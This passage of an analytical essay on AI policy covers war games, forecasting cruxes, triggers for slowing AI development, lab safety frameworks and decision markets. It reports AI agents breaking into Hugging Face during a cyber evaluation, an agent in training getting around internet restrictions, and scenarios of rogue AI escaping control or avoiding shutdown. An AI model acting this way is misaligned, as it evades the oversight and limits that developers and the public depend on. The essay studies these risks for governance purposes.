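Three of RAND's reports share the title *Infinite Potential*. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) cover a scenario called Two Moonshots; Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) cover Robot Insurgency; and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover Viral Uplift, in which an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Cass-Beggs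 and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* covers the last exercise in the table, which was held in Ottawa.

| Exercise | Participants | Runs | Does anyone play a rival? | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Teams for states and companies | 43 | Yes | Facilitators' lessons |
| AI Futures Project | Governments, laboratories, AI systems and others | About 25 before AI 2027 | Yes | A scenario and players' anecdotes |
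| Two Moonshots | American security advisers | 6 | No | Organisers' report |
| Robot Insurgency | 50 people in total | 4 | No | Organisers' report |
| Viral Uplift | 119 people in total | 10 | No | Organisers' report |
| RAND in Europe | 15 to 20 senior officials per run | 3 | No | Organisers' report |
| Canadian workshop | About 30 people | 1 | No | Organisers' report |

Two Moonshots comes closest to testing the choice between continuing and slowing AI development. The players learn that China plans to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claims to have reached it already and wants the government's help. Predd and colleagues report that players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding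 with China. The exercise shows what the players disagreed about, but it had no Chinese player to accept or refuse the understanding.

In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is behind it. If China was responsible, players wanted to prepare for it to move against Taiwan. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted China's help to contain it. These responses were hard to combine, so players also looked for measures that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. In the second turn, they learned that AI agents were responsible, regardless of what they had recommended in the first. The format can therefore show how American officials might misread an attack, but not how anyone would respond to their mistake.

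In the European exercises, players acting as cabinet ministers faced criminals who were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Shamir and colleagues found that without agreed thresholds, the players spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis instead of responding to it. That is a good reason to agree on triggers early, though it doesn't show that a real cabinet would act when one was met. In the second turn, an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download, and the ministers lost their leverage over the first model's developer. A plan to slow down at a trigger can fail in the same way if the capability has already spread.

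The Canadian exercise was a scenarios workshop rather than a war game. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, brought together security officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. They discussed five scenarios for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, participants' recommendations included preventing anyone in the world from developing AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable.

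That is the strongest support for slowing down from any of these exercises, but the workshop did little to test it. The organisers chose the scenarios to bring out neglected dangers, and nobody played a government that might refuse to take part. Their report draws on background literature as well as the discussion.

### Playing the same game with and without an agreement

An organiser can compare actions by running the same game many times and changing only one thing. For example, half the groups, chosen at random, could start with a verified agreement in force, and the other half without one. The roles, briefings, turns and other rules stay the same. Before the first game, the organiser decides which outcomes to count, such as humans losing control of an AI system by the last turn.

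The choice has to be random because, if each group decided for itself whether to sign, the groups that signed would probably be the more trusting ones, whose games might have gone better anyway. It would also be useful to know how often groups sign when they have the option, but measuring that requires a separate set of games.

Let p be the share of games that end in disaster without the agreement, and q the share with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organiser needs roughly

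7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

games of each version. If the agreement cuts disasters from 60% of games to 40%, that is about 95 of each, or 190 in total. With ten players and three hours per game, they would take 5,700 player-hours. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year, which took a little over 1,400 player-hours. If the agreement cut disasters from 80% to 40%, about 20 games of each version would be enough, and those would take only 1,200 player-hours.

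Results from a handful of games can easily be misleading. If an agreement really lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 40%, and each version is played four times, there is a 41% chance that the games with the agreement will produce at least as many disasters as the games without it.

None of the organisers seems to have published a comparison like this. The nearest thing is an anecdote from someone who played the AI Futures Project's game twice. In the first game, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and the AIs won easily. The player attributed this to China having much less leverage. But with one game of each kind, chance or the choice of players could have produced the difference. The first game also assumed a far more capable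 and committed American government than the organisers expect, so it is weak evidence of whether a real one could bring about a pause.

RAND is better placed to try, since it reports hundreds of simulations on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page, although the four reports above cover only 23. Smith and colleagues plan to look for patterns across many runs of a single scenario to judge which policies are best. However, they slightly changed Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, and RAND's exercise on network attacks also changed over its six runs. Such changes are a sensible way to improve an exercise, but they make the runs harder to compare.

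Finding a flaw in a plan takes far fewer games than measuring how much the plan reduces risk. If each game has a 20% chance of exposing a particular loophole, four games have a 59% chance of exposing it and ten have an 89% chance. A government with the budget for ten games should therefore use them to look for loopholes in its preferred agreement, not to measure the agreement's effect on risk.

### Who plays and who writes the rules

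Even hundreds of runs of a game would show only how its players behave under its rules. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts. One of the four runs had a single official and nine junior analysts. RAND invited officials mainly because they worked on AI or national security or had shown an interest in AI, so they may take AI's dangers more seriously than the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis. Players also don't risk losing an election or starting a war. An organiser can check how much the choice of players matters by giving the same role to different kinds of people, for example specialists on the Chinese government in some games and AI researchers in others.

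The designers' beliefs affect the results more directly. If the rules give inspectors a 30% chance per turn of spotting a secret training run that lasts three turns, they will catch 66% of such runs. At 10% per turn, they would catch 27%, and the agreement would look much weaker. Playing more games would only measure the consequences of the designer's guess more precisely. The organiser should play the game under both values and ask verification specialists which is closer to the truth.

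The script of a crisis exercise can also shape its findings. Smith and colleagues focused on loss of control because the potential harm is so large. Their players wanted better ways to analyse and contain rogue AI, as would be expected in a scenario where rogue AI is spreading around the world. The analysts also recorded capabilities that players had only implied would be useful, so the published priorities partly reflect the analysts' judgement.

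### Language models as players

If language models could stand in for people, an organiser could run hundreds of games overnight. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested an AI system in the role of a hostile state, in a war game with NATO defence attachés about an Arctic crisis. According to the institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the aim was to find out whether such a system could credibly simulate a state's behaviour.

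A model can make moves that defence attachés would each judge credible for a state, yet choose them more or less often than people would. If human players break an agreement in 30% of games and the model does so in 10%, running ten thousand simulated games would only estimate the 10% more precisely. To test whether the model is a fair substitute for people, the organiser has to give both the same role and briefing and compare how often they choose each action. She has to do this both with and without the agreement, because a model could match people in the first case and not in the second. In the Freeciv experiment, one model's forecasts became much less accurate when the researchers changed a civilisation's government.

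Until a model passes that test, it is best used for trial runs of the game. These can reveal contradictory rules, or a move that wins every time, before the organiser asks 15 senior officials to spend an afternoon playing.

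## Finding early indicators and setting triggers for action

A government that plans to slow AI development only when a trigger is met needs indicators to watch until then. Many of the outcomes it fears are decades away, so forecasters look for questions whose answers will be known within a few years and would change their view of the distant outcome. They call these questions cruxes. For example, someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% might raise it to 13% if an AI system escapes its developers' control by 2030, and lower it to 3% if none does.

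### Measuring what an answer would teach

The value of information can be measured in several ways. The simplest is the expected squared change in the forecast. If U is the distant outcome and c the early event, it is

P(c) × [P(U given c) − P(U)]² + P(not c) × [P(U given not c) − P(U)]²

If the forecaster above thinks an escape is 20% likely, the value of the question about an escape is 0.2 × 0.08² + 0.8 × 0.02², or 0.0016. The greatest possible value is P(U) × (1 − P(U)), here 0.0475, which she would get only by learning for certain whether U will happen. The question is therefore worth about 3.4% of the maximum. She should also expect the answer to improve her Brier score on U by 0.0016.

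Her probabilities have to be consistent. A 20% chance of 13% and an 80% chance of 3% average to 5%, as they should. People often fail this check, which can be useful because it teaches them something about their own beliefs. In an example from *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, someone starts with a forecast of 10%, but their answers about a related event imply 13%.

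*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) points out that other measures can rank the same questions differently. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the expected improvement in a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, and so gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities. On this measure, the question about an escape is worth 6.8% of the maximum, twice as much as with the Brier score.

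### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews could produce better cruxes than the questions people already discuss. They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then listed events that were at least 10% likely by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. She picked the best event, said how far it would move her forecast, and did the same for two later dates. The result is a conditional tree, where each fork is an event that happens or doesn't and each branch ends in a new probability of extinction.

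FRI's staff turned these ideas into 75 questions with checkable answers. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and FRI used quick ratings like these to choose a shortlist. The same eight forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts answered a few questions each, so every expert average below comes from only five or six people.

| Event | By | Value to superforecasters (% of maximum) | Value to experts (% of maximum) |
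|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts see no useful global response | 2050 | 6.3 | Not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
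| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| AI spending is high, but safety remains very difficult and politicians neglect it | 2070 | 0.5 | 10.2 |
| No AGI exists that passes tests of whether it is aligned (has the goals its developers intended) | 2070 | 0.4 | 14.7 |

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites, and the best scored only 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions. However, the comparison favoured the interview questions, because most of them had passed a screening that relied heavily on the same superforecasters, whereas FRI chose the website questions mainly for their popularity.

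The ranking is also fragile. One superforecaster gave the event in the 2030 question about AI cutting people off a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That forecast scores 25% of the maximum on FRI's measure and about 5% on the squared measure. Without this person, the question's average would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions in the superforecasters' ratings, so a government should treat the table as a list of candidate indicators.

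The experts' answers are less useful for early warning, because their two most informative questions resolve in 2070 and their best question for 2030 is worth only 1.3% of the maximum. Watching several indicators together may help. When seven superforecasters considered combinations of four leading questions, their average probability of extinction was about 11 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did.

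The experts' forecasts also implied that extinction was more than twice as likely if AI cut many people off in this way as if it didn't. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) discussed the study, a reader objected that such a warning might frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the risk. FRI replied that the sample was tiny and that this kind of event might not provoke a useful response. In another FRI study, the worried participants lowered their estimates when they imagined AI killing large numbers of people. An event can be evidence of danger and also prompt a response that reduces it, so officials should ask forecasters what response they assume.

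Because interviews take so much work, researchers have also asked language models to propose cruxes. Dai and colleagues gave eight models 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and measured how far the market price moved around the time each crux was settled. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. But these cruxes resolve within a month, and prices also move for unrelated reasons, so the test doesn't show how well a model could suggest indicators for 2100.

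### Why the two camps stay apart

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes FRI's attempt to find cruxes that would narrow the disagreement about AI risk. For eight weeks in spring 2023, 11 people who worried about AI worked with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but half of those who lowered their estimates attributed this to growing public and political attention to AI risk. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

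The participants made forecasts on 33 near-term cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer should narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%. Several answers together might narrow it further, but FRI didn't ask about combinations.

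Arithmetic explains part of this. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't, without contradiction, see more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The two groups also disagreed mostly about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the groups were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm at some point in the next thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%.

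A government therefore shouldn't expect the evidence of the next few years to produce agreement about 2100, but it may still get agreement on a trigger. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would persuade them more than theory, and the worried participants said that several years without such demonstrations would reassure them, so both groups could accept tests of those capabilities as an indicator. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance.

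### From an indicator to a trigger

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on forecasting tournaments, argues that tracking early events helps only if they are precursors of the danger and point to something people can do about it. The answer to a question can be informative without changing a decision. If a government would slow AI development once the risk reached 10%, the question about an escape matters, because a "yes" raises the estimate to 13%. If the government would act only at 20%, neither answer would change what it does.

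Suppose a government fears AI systems that can carry out long attacks on well-defended networks. Its indicator could be the longest attack, measured in hours of expert work, that the best system completes in tests. The government then has to set a threshold and name an owner, the official who must act when the indicator crosses that threshold. It also needs a prepared response, such as repairing vulnerable networks and restricting access to the model, and enough lead time to finish it before the danger arrives.

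If this capability doubles every four months and the response takes eight, the capability will quadruple while the government is responding. If the danger starts at 80 hours, the threshold therefore has to be 20. Suppose tests take place every two months, and checking a result takes another month. Then the response may finish 11 months after the capability first reaches the threshold, which has to come down to about 12 hours. (If the indicator is METR's time horizon, even the 20-hour threshold is above the range METR can measure reliably.)

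The threshold also depends on the trend continuing. If the doubling time shortens to three months, a system that has just reached 20 hours will reach 80 in six months, two months before the response is finished. If the best system is already at 25 hours when the government writes its plan, no threshold can give the government enough time. It has to slow development now, find a faster response, or accept a period without protection.

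A lower threshold reduces the chance of missing a danger but causes more false alarms. Suppose that in ten of every 100 reviews, the danger is less than eight months away. A high threshold catches six of the ten and raises five false alarms. A low one catches nine and raises 18 false alarms, so two thirds of its alarms are false. Lowering the threshold catches three more dangers but adds 13 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 4.3 times as much harm as a false alarm.

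Officials who have responded to several false alarms may ignore a real one. A government can reduce this risk by setting a low threshold for modest measures, such as extra tests and better security, and a higher one for a slowdown. Preparation can also reduce false alarms. If it cuts the response time from eight months to four, the threshold in the example can rise from 20 hours to 40.

### The laboratories' thresholds

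Laboratories' safety frameworks are the closest thing to such triggers that now exists. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. Under its 2025 version, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reached that level, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

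OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, as a precaution, when it published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, just under seven months later. If OpenAI had started preparing a response at High and needed eight months to finish, the response would not have been ready by then.

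A serious incident had already happened by then. From 11 to 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) and OpenAI's incident report. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). *Path to Astra* adds that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests.

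OpenAI deserves some credit for acting before it was sure, since that makes a missed alarm less likely. But only 27 days passed between the warning and the release. OpenAI could have prepared well or required little of its safeguards, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The pauses also came after the Hugging Face attack, so they are weak evidence of what the threshold would have achieved alone.

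OpenAI's broadest pause seems to have followed an incident rather than a test score. On 20 September, an agent in training got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer. In both accounts, the warning came from something an agent had already done, which would be too late for a danger that causes harm the first time it occurs.

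Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This exception has some justification, because a laboratory that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But it applies when the race is close, which is also when laboratories are most tempted to cut corners. If two leading laboratories are level and both follow this rule, neither pauses, even if each would be willing to pause if the other did.

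### What makes a trigger bind

A trigger works only if whoever set it still has a reason to act on it when doing so has become burdensome. The Anthropic case shows that a promise is weak when the company that made it can also withdraw it. A voluntary promise can still have some effect through reputation, and a laboratory may slow down without having promised to. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, months after dropping the pledge, it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

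Outside measurement would help because a laboratory under pressure can choose easier tests or interpret a borderline result in its own favor. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). If evaluators can only report that a threshold has been crossed, the company still decides what to do. A regulator with the power to stop a training run would take that decision away from the company, and a legal penalty would give the company a reason to obey even if its leaders had changed their minds.

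Two further rules would address the weaknesses in Anthropic's pledge. Any change that weakens a trigger could be delayed by a year, so that a company can't remove the trigger just as it is about to apply. Rivals could also agree on a joint trigger that requires each to pause if an outside body confirms that the others have paused. This would remove the fear of pausing alone, but it depends on a working verification system.

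Commitments can also be too rigid. Indicators go out of date, and a rule that forces a long halt after a faulty test would do a lot of harm with no benefit. A compromise is to make only the first step automatic. When the indicator crosses the threshold, the largest training run stops for at least 30 days, and it restarts only if a named person outside the company signs a published explanation of why restarting is safe.

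## Estimating how an action would change a risk

Halting a training run when an indicator crosses a threshold is worthwhile only if the halt makes people safer. To find out whether it would, a government needs two forecasts of the risk, one if it acts and one if it doesn't, under the same background conditions. One of the most detailed attempts at this concerns safeguards against epidemics, but anyone forecasting the effect of a slowdown would face the same problems.

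### Safeguards against an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They first answered without any conditions, then for 13 possible AI capabilities, and then with safeguards in place. These are some of the median expert's answers:

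| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last row combines several safeguards. Developers have to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Major economies also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar molecules to check their customers and orders.

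At face value, the package cuts the risk by 0.85 percentage points a year once AI has the capability. Since each such epidemic kills more than 100,000 people, that would save at least 850 lives a year on average. But the 0.4% is for all the safeguards together, so a government that could introduce only one of them can't tell from it how much that one would reduce the risk.

The two medians also don't show how much the typical expert thinks the safeguards would help. Suppose three experts put the risk without safeguards at 0.4%, 1.25% and 3%, and the risk with them at 0.35%, 1.2% and 0.4%. The medians are 1.25% and 0.4%, as in the study, a drop of about two thirds. But the first expert thinks safeguards would remove only 12.5% of the risk, and the second only 4%. To find the typical opinion, the organisers should calculate the reduction each expert expects and take the median.

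The reduction also applies only if AI gains the capability. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3%, and the risk given the capability at 1.25%, can't consistently think the capability is more than 24% likely (0.3 / 1.25). By her estimates, the package's effect in that scenario reduces the overall risk by at most 0.2 percentage points a year.

Finally, no single government can introduce the whole package. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) describe a US Senate bill that would require private companies to screen orders, and a European proposal that they expect to pass in 2027. British guidance is voluntary, and China has no national screening policy, although some of its large suppliers say they screen. Mehta and Hopkins think an American requirement could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, because foreign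 suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. That is a large effect for one country's law, but the experts were asked to assume the whole package.

A forecaster can check such estimates by calculating the risk from its parts. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) multiplies the number of people able to carry out an attack by the share who would try and by the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic. In his main scenario, AI makes many more science graduates capable of an attack, which raises the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody adds new safeguards. His 90% ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and from 0.15% to 13% after it.

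The sevenfold increase is more reliable than either risk estimate, because some of the most uncertain numbers are the same in both calculations. If attempts are half as likely to become epidemics as Righetti assumes, both risks halve and the ratio stays at seven. The median estimates from the 11 people who reviewed his report were 0.1% and 0.6%, a sixfold increase. This is fairly close to the fivefold increase in the earlier study, but the two results aren't independent, because the institute behind that study also helped run Righetti's survey.

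### Testing one step in a laboratory

A mistake about a single step can go unnoticed when experts estimate a whole chain of events. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 people to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from mid-2025, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Because the assignment was random, any difference in results larger than chance would produce was an effect of access to the models.

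Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, before the results were known, what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
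| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, though the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

Five people succeeded in the first group and four in the second. With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the models' effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of nine percentage points to an increase of six. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the 15-point gap between the median forecasts, but the models could still have nearly doubled novices' success rate.

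When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the result, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Such a small revision is reasonable because the question also covered accidental releases, which have little to do with novices using chatbots, and because the models available in 2028 will be better than those in the trial. The revision was also small compared with the original disagreement. A quarter of the forecasters had started at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold range.

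Parry and colleagues also asked about hypothetical repeats of the trial. If 25% of novices succeeded with newer models and 5% without them, the median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.7%. But the forecasters expected much lower success rates with language models, with medians of 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. The trial's tasks differ from synthesising influenza, but these forecasts suggest that the earlier study's scenario, in which half of non-experts can synthesise it, is a long way off. However, forecasters have often underestimated AI, and the safeguards are mainly meant for later models.

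Another of the earlier study's scenarios has already happened. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. If passing the test by itself made an epidemic five times as likely, the later forecasters should have started near 1.5%, but their median was 0.3%. They were different people, and their slightly different question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the gap may exist because experts who had to imagine AI passing the test by early 2026 also imagined much faster AI progress in general, and raised their forecasts because of that.

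### When a helpful law looks harmful

A conditional forecast gives the probability of a catastrophe in the futures where a government passes a law. Those futures may differ from the rest in other ways, which can make a good law look bad.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI turns out to be evidently dangerous. If it does, a legislature is much more likely to pass a law slowing AI development, and the law would halve the risk of catastrophe.

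| | Danger evident (30%) | Danger not evident (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 10% | 1% |

The law passes in 31% of all possible futures, made up of 24% in which the danger is evident (0.3 × 0.8) and 7% in which it isn't (0.7 × 0.1). The probability of catastrophe given the law is therefore

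(0.24 × 10% + 0.07 × 1%) / 0.31 ≈ 8.0%

It doesn't pass in the other 69%, made up of 6% with evident danger and 63% without. The probability of catastrophe given no law is

(0.06 × 20% + 0.63 × 2%) / 0.69 ≈ 3.6%

The law halves the risk in every case, but it usually passes when AI is dangerous. A minister who compared the two conditional forecasts would therefore wrongly conclude that the law more than doubles the risk, even though both forecasts are correct.

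To correct this, the analyst first looks for common causes, meaning facts that affect both the chance of the law and the risk. Here there is one, whether AI is evidently dangerous. She then asks for the risk with and without the law in each case, which gives the last two rows of the table. Finally she weights the cases by how likely they are overall, 30% and 70%, instead of by how common they are among futures with the law. If the government imposed the law whatever happened, the risk would be

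0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%

and if it never passed the law, the risk would be

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%

In this causal forecast, the law halves the risk. The forecast assumes that the analyst has found every common cause and measured it well. Suppose she can't observe the danger, only a public warning sign that is right 80% of the time, while the legislature has secret briefings and knows the truth. If she adjusts for the sign in the same way, she gets a risk of 6.8% with the law and 4.1% without it, so the law still looks harmful, though less so than before.

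Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. If the law works partly by persuading a rival country to slow down, an analyst who compares only futures in which the rival slows down will miss that benefit. She should adjust for facts settled before the decision, but not for its consequences.

The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no common cause, so ten causes give 1,024, far too many to put to a panel of people. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could work through them all, and says at least one company already tries something similar. However, nobody has published a study of how well this works, and AI systems have been worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

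The biorisk study made part of this adjustment by telling experts what AI could do before asking about safeguards, but other common causes remained. A government might require DNA sellers to screen orders because somebody has just attempted an attack, in which case the 0.4% would understate how much screening reduces the risk. Or the governments most likely to require screening might also be the best prepared for epidemics, in which case the 0.4% would overstate its effect, because their hospitals and vaccines would also be reducing the risk.

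### Markets that advise on a decision

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that prediction markets could compare actions. In a decision market, traders bet separately on the outcome of each option. Once somebody chooses an option, the organiser cancels the bets on the others and returns the money. For example, Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, compare the chance of war if the United States moves troops with the chance if it doesn't. He calls government by such markets "futarchy".

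In the invented example, a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens, with bets cancelled unless the law passes, should trade at about 8 cents. The same contract with bets cancelled if the law passes should trade at about 3.6 cents. These prices ignore interest and assume that traders survive to collect. Anyone who followed them would reject a law that halves the risk. Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias and already lists it in his slides. An early post on the subject, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, describes a choice between two presidential candidates that has no effect on the risk of nuclear attack, yet the probability of an attack is one in three given one winner and one in four given the other.

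*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by Dynomight, argues that the bias remains even if the market itself makes the decision. Suppose a market chooses between two coins by flipping the one whose contracts cost more, and each contract pays $1 if its coin lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is slightly better, but if traders will learn which way B always lands before the market closes, B's contracts are worth nearly $1 now. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the market will flip it, and its contracts will pay $1. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the market won't flip it, and traders will get their money back.

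*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how someone then ran this as a real market on the prediction website Manifold. Traders knew that coin A was more likely to land heads, but they still bid coin B's price well above A's.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that these prices are biased but attributes the bias to timing. Traders set the price, then information arrives, and then somebody uses that information to decide. The Manifold market's prices were accurate by the time it closed, so anyone who waited until then would have chosen well. The remedy is to make the decision at a time everyone knows and read the prices immediately before it. If the time is uncertain, a new market can open at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

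He also wants people with inside information to trade, so that prices reflect what the decision-makers know. That would be awkward for a slowdown, because the important information might be a secret intelligence report on a Chinese laboratory or an unpublished test of a new model, and an official who traded on it would reveal some of it through the price.

The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions by coin toss, which doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, and to cancel the bets on the rest. Suppose a legislature settles 5% of such decisions by tossing a coin and the others as it likes. If the organiser lets all the bets stand, the contract for the law trades at 7.6 cents and the one for no law at 3.7 cents, hardly different from before. If she cancels the bets on decisions the coin didn't make, the prices become 3.7 cents with the law and 7.4 cents without it, which are the causal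 forecasts.

Traders might then ignore the market, because they would get their money back 95% of the time. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that addresses this by raising the payoffs for bets on whether published research holds up when other scientists repeat it. If each study has a 5% chance of being repeated, traders who bet on one that is chosen receive 20 times the usual amount.

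Choosing partly at random also gives experts less reason to lie. Suppose a government wants the policy more likely to succeed, and pays an expert for accuracy on the policy it chooses. Policy A has a 60% chance of success and policy B has 10%. B's outcome is easier to predict, so the expert expects a better score if the government chooses it. She therefore says that A has only a 5% chance. The government chooses B, and nobody finds out that she lied about A. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that even a neutral, fully informed trader may profit by causing a worse option to be chosen. If every option has some chance of being chosen, and rewards are scaled up to match, a false forecast can be exposed and the expert can expect to earn the most by being honest.

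*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that a government that randomizes its decisions to get honest forecasts must sometimes choose an action it expects to be worse. In the slowdown example, a coin toss that blocked the law when AI was evidently dangerous would add ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and no legislature would accept that to improve a market price.

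Hanson suggests a less harmful version in Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*, which randomly rejects about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead but never adopts bad policies at random. This should give a good estimate of what happens without a change, but he concedes that the estimate of what happens with one could still be biased.

Governments could randomise smaller decisions more easily. A regulator with 20 AI developers to audit and enough staff for ten could draw lots to decide which ten go first, then compare how many serious security faults each group has a year later. This would show whether audits reduce such faults. Randomising couldn't show what a national slowdown in AI development would do, because a government can't slow development in half of a country and compare it with the rest, and much of the effect depends on how rivals respond.

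### An early attempt on AI policy

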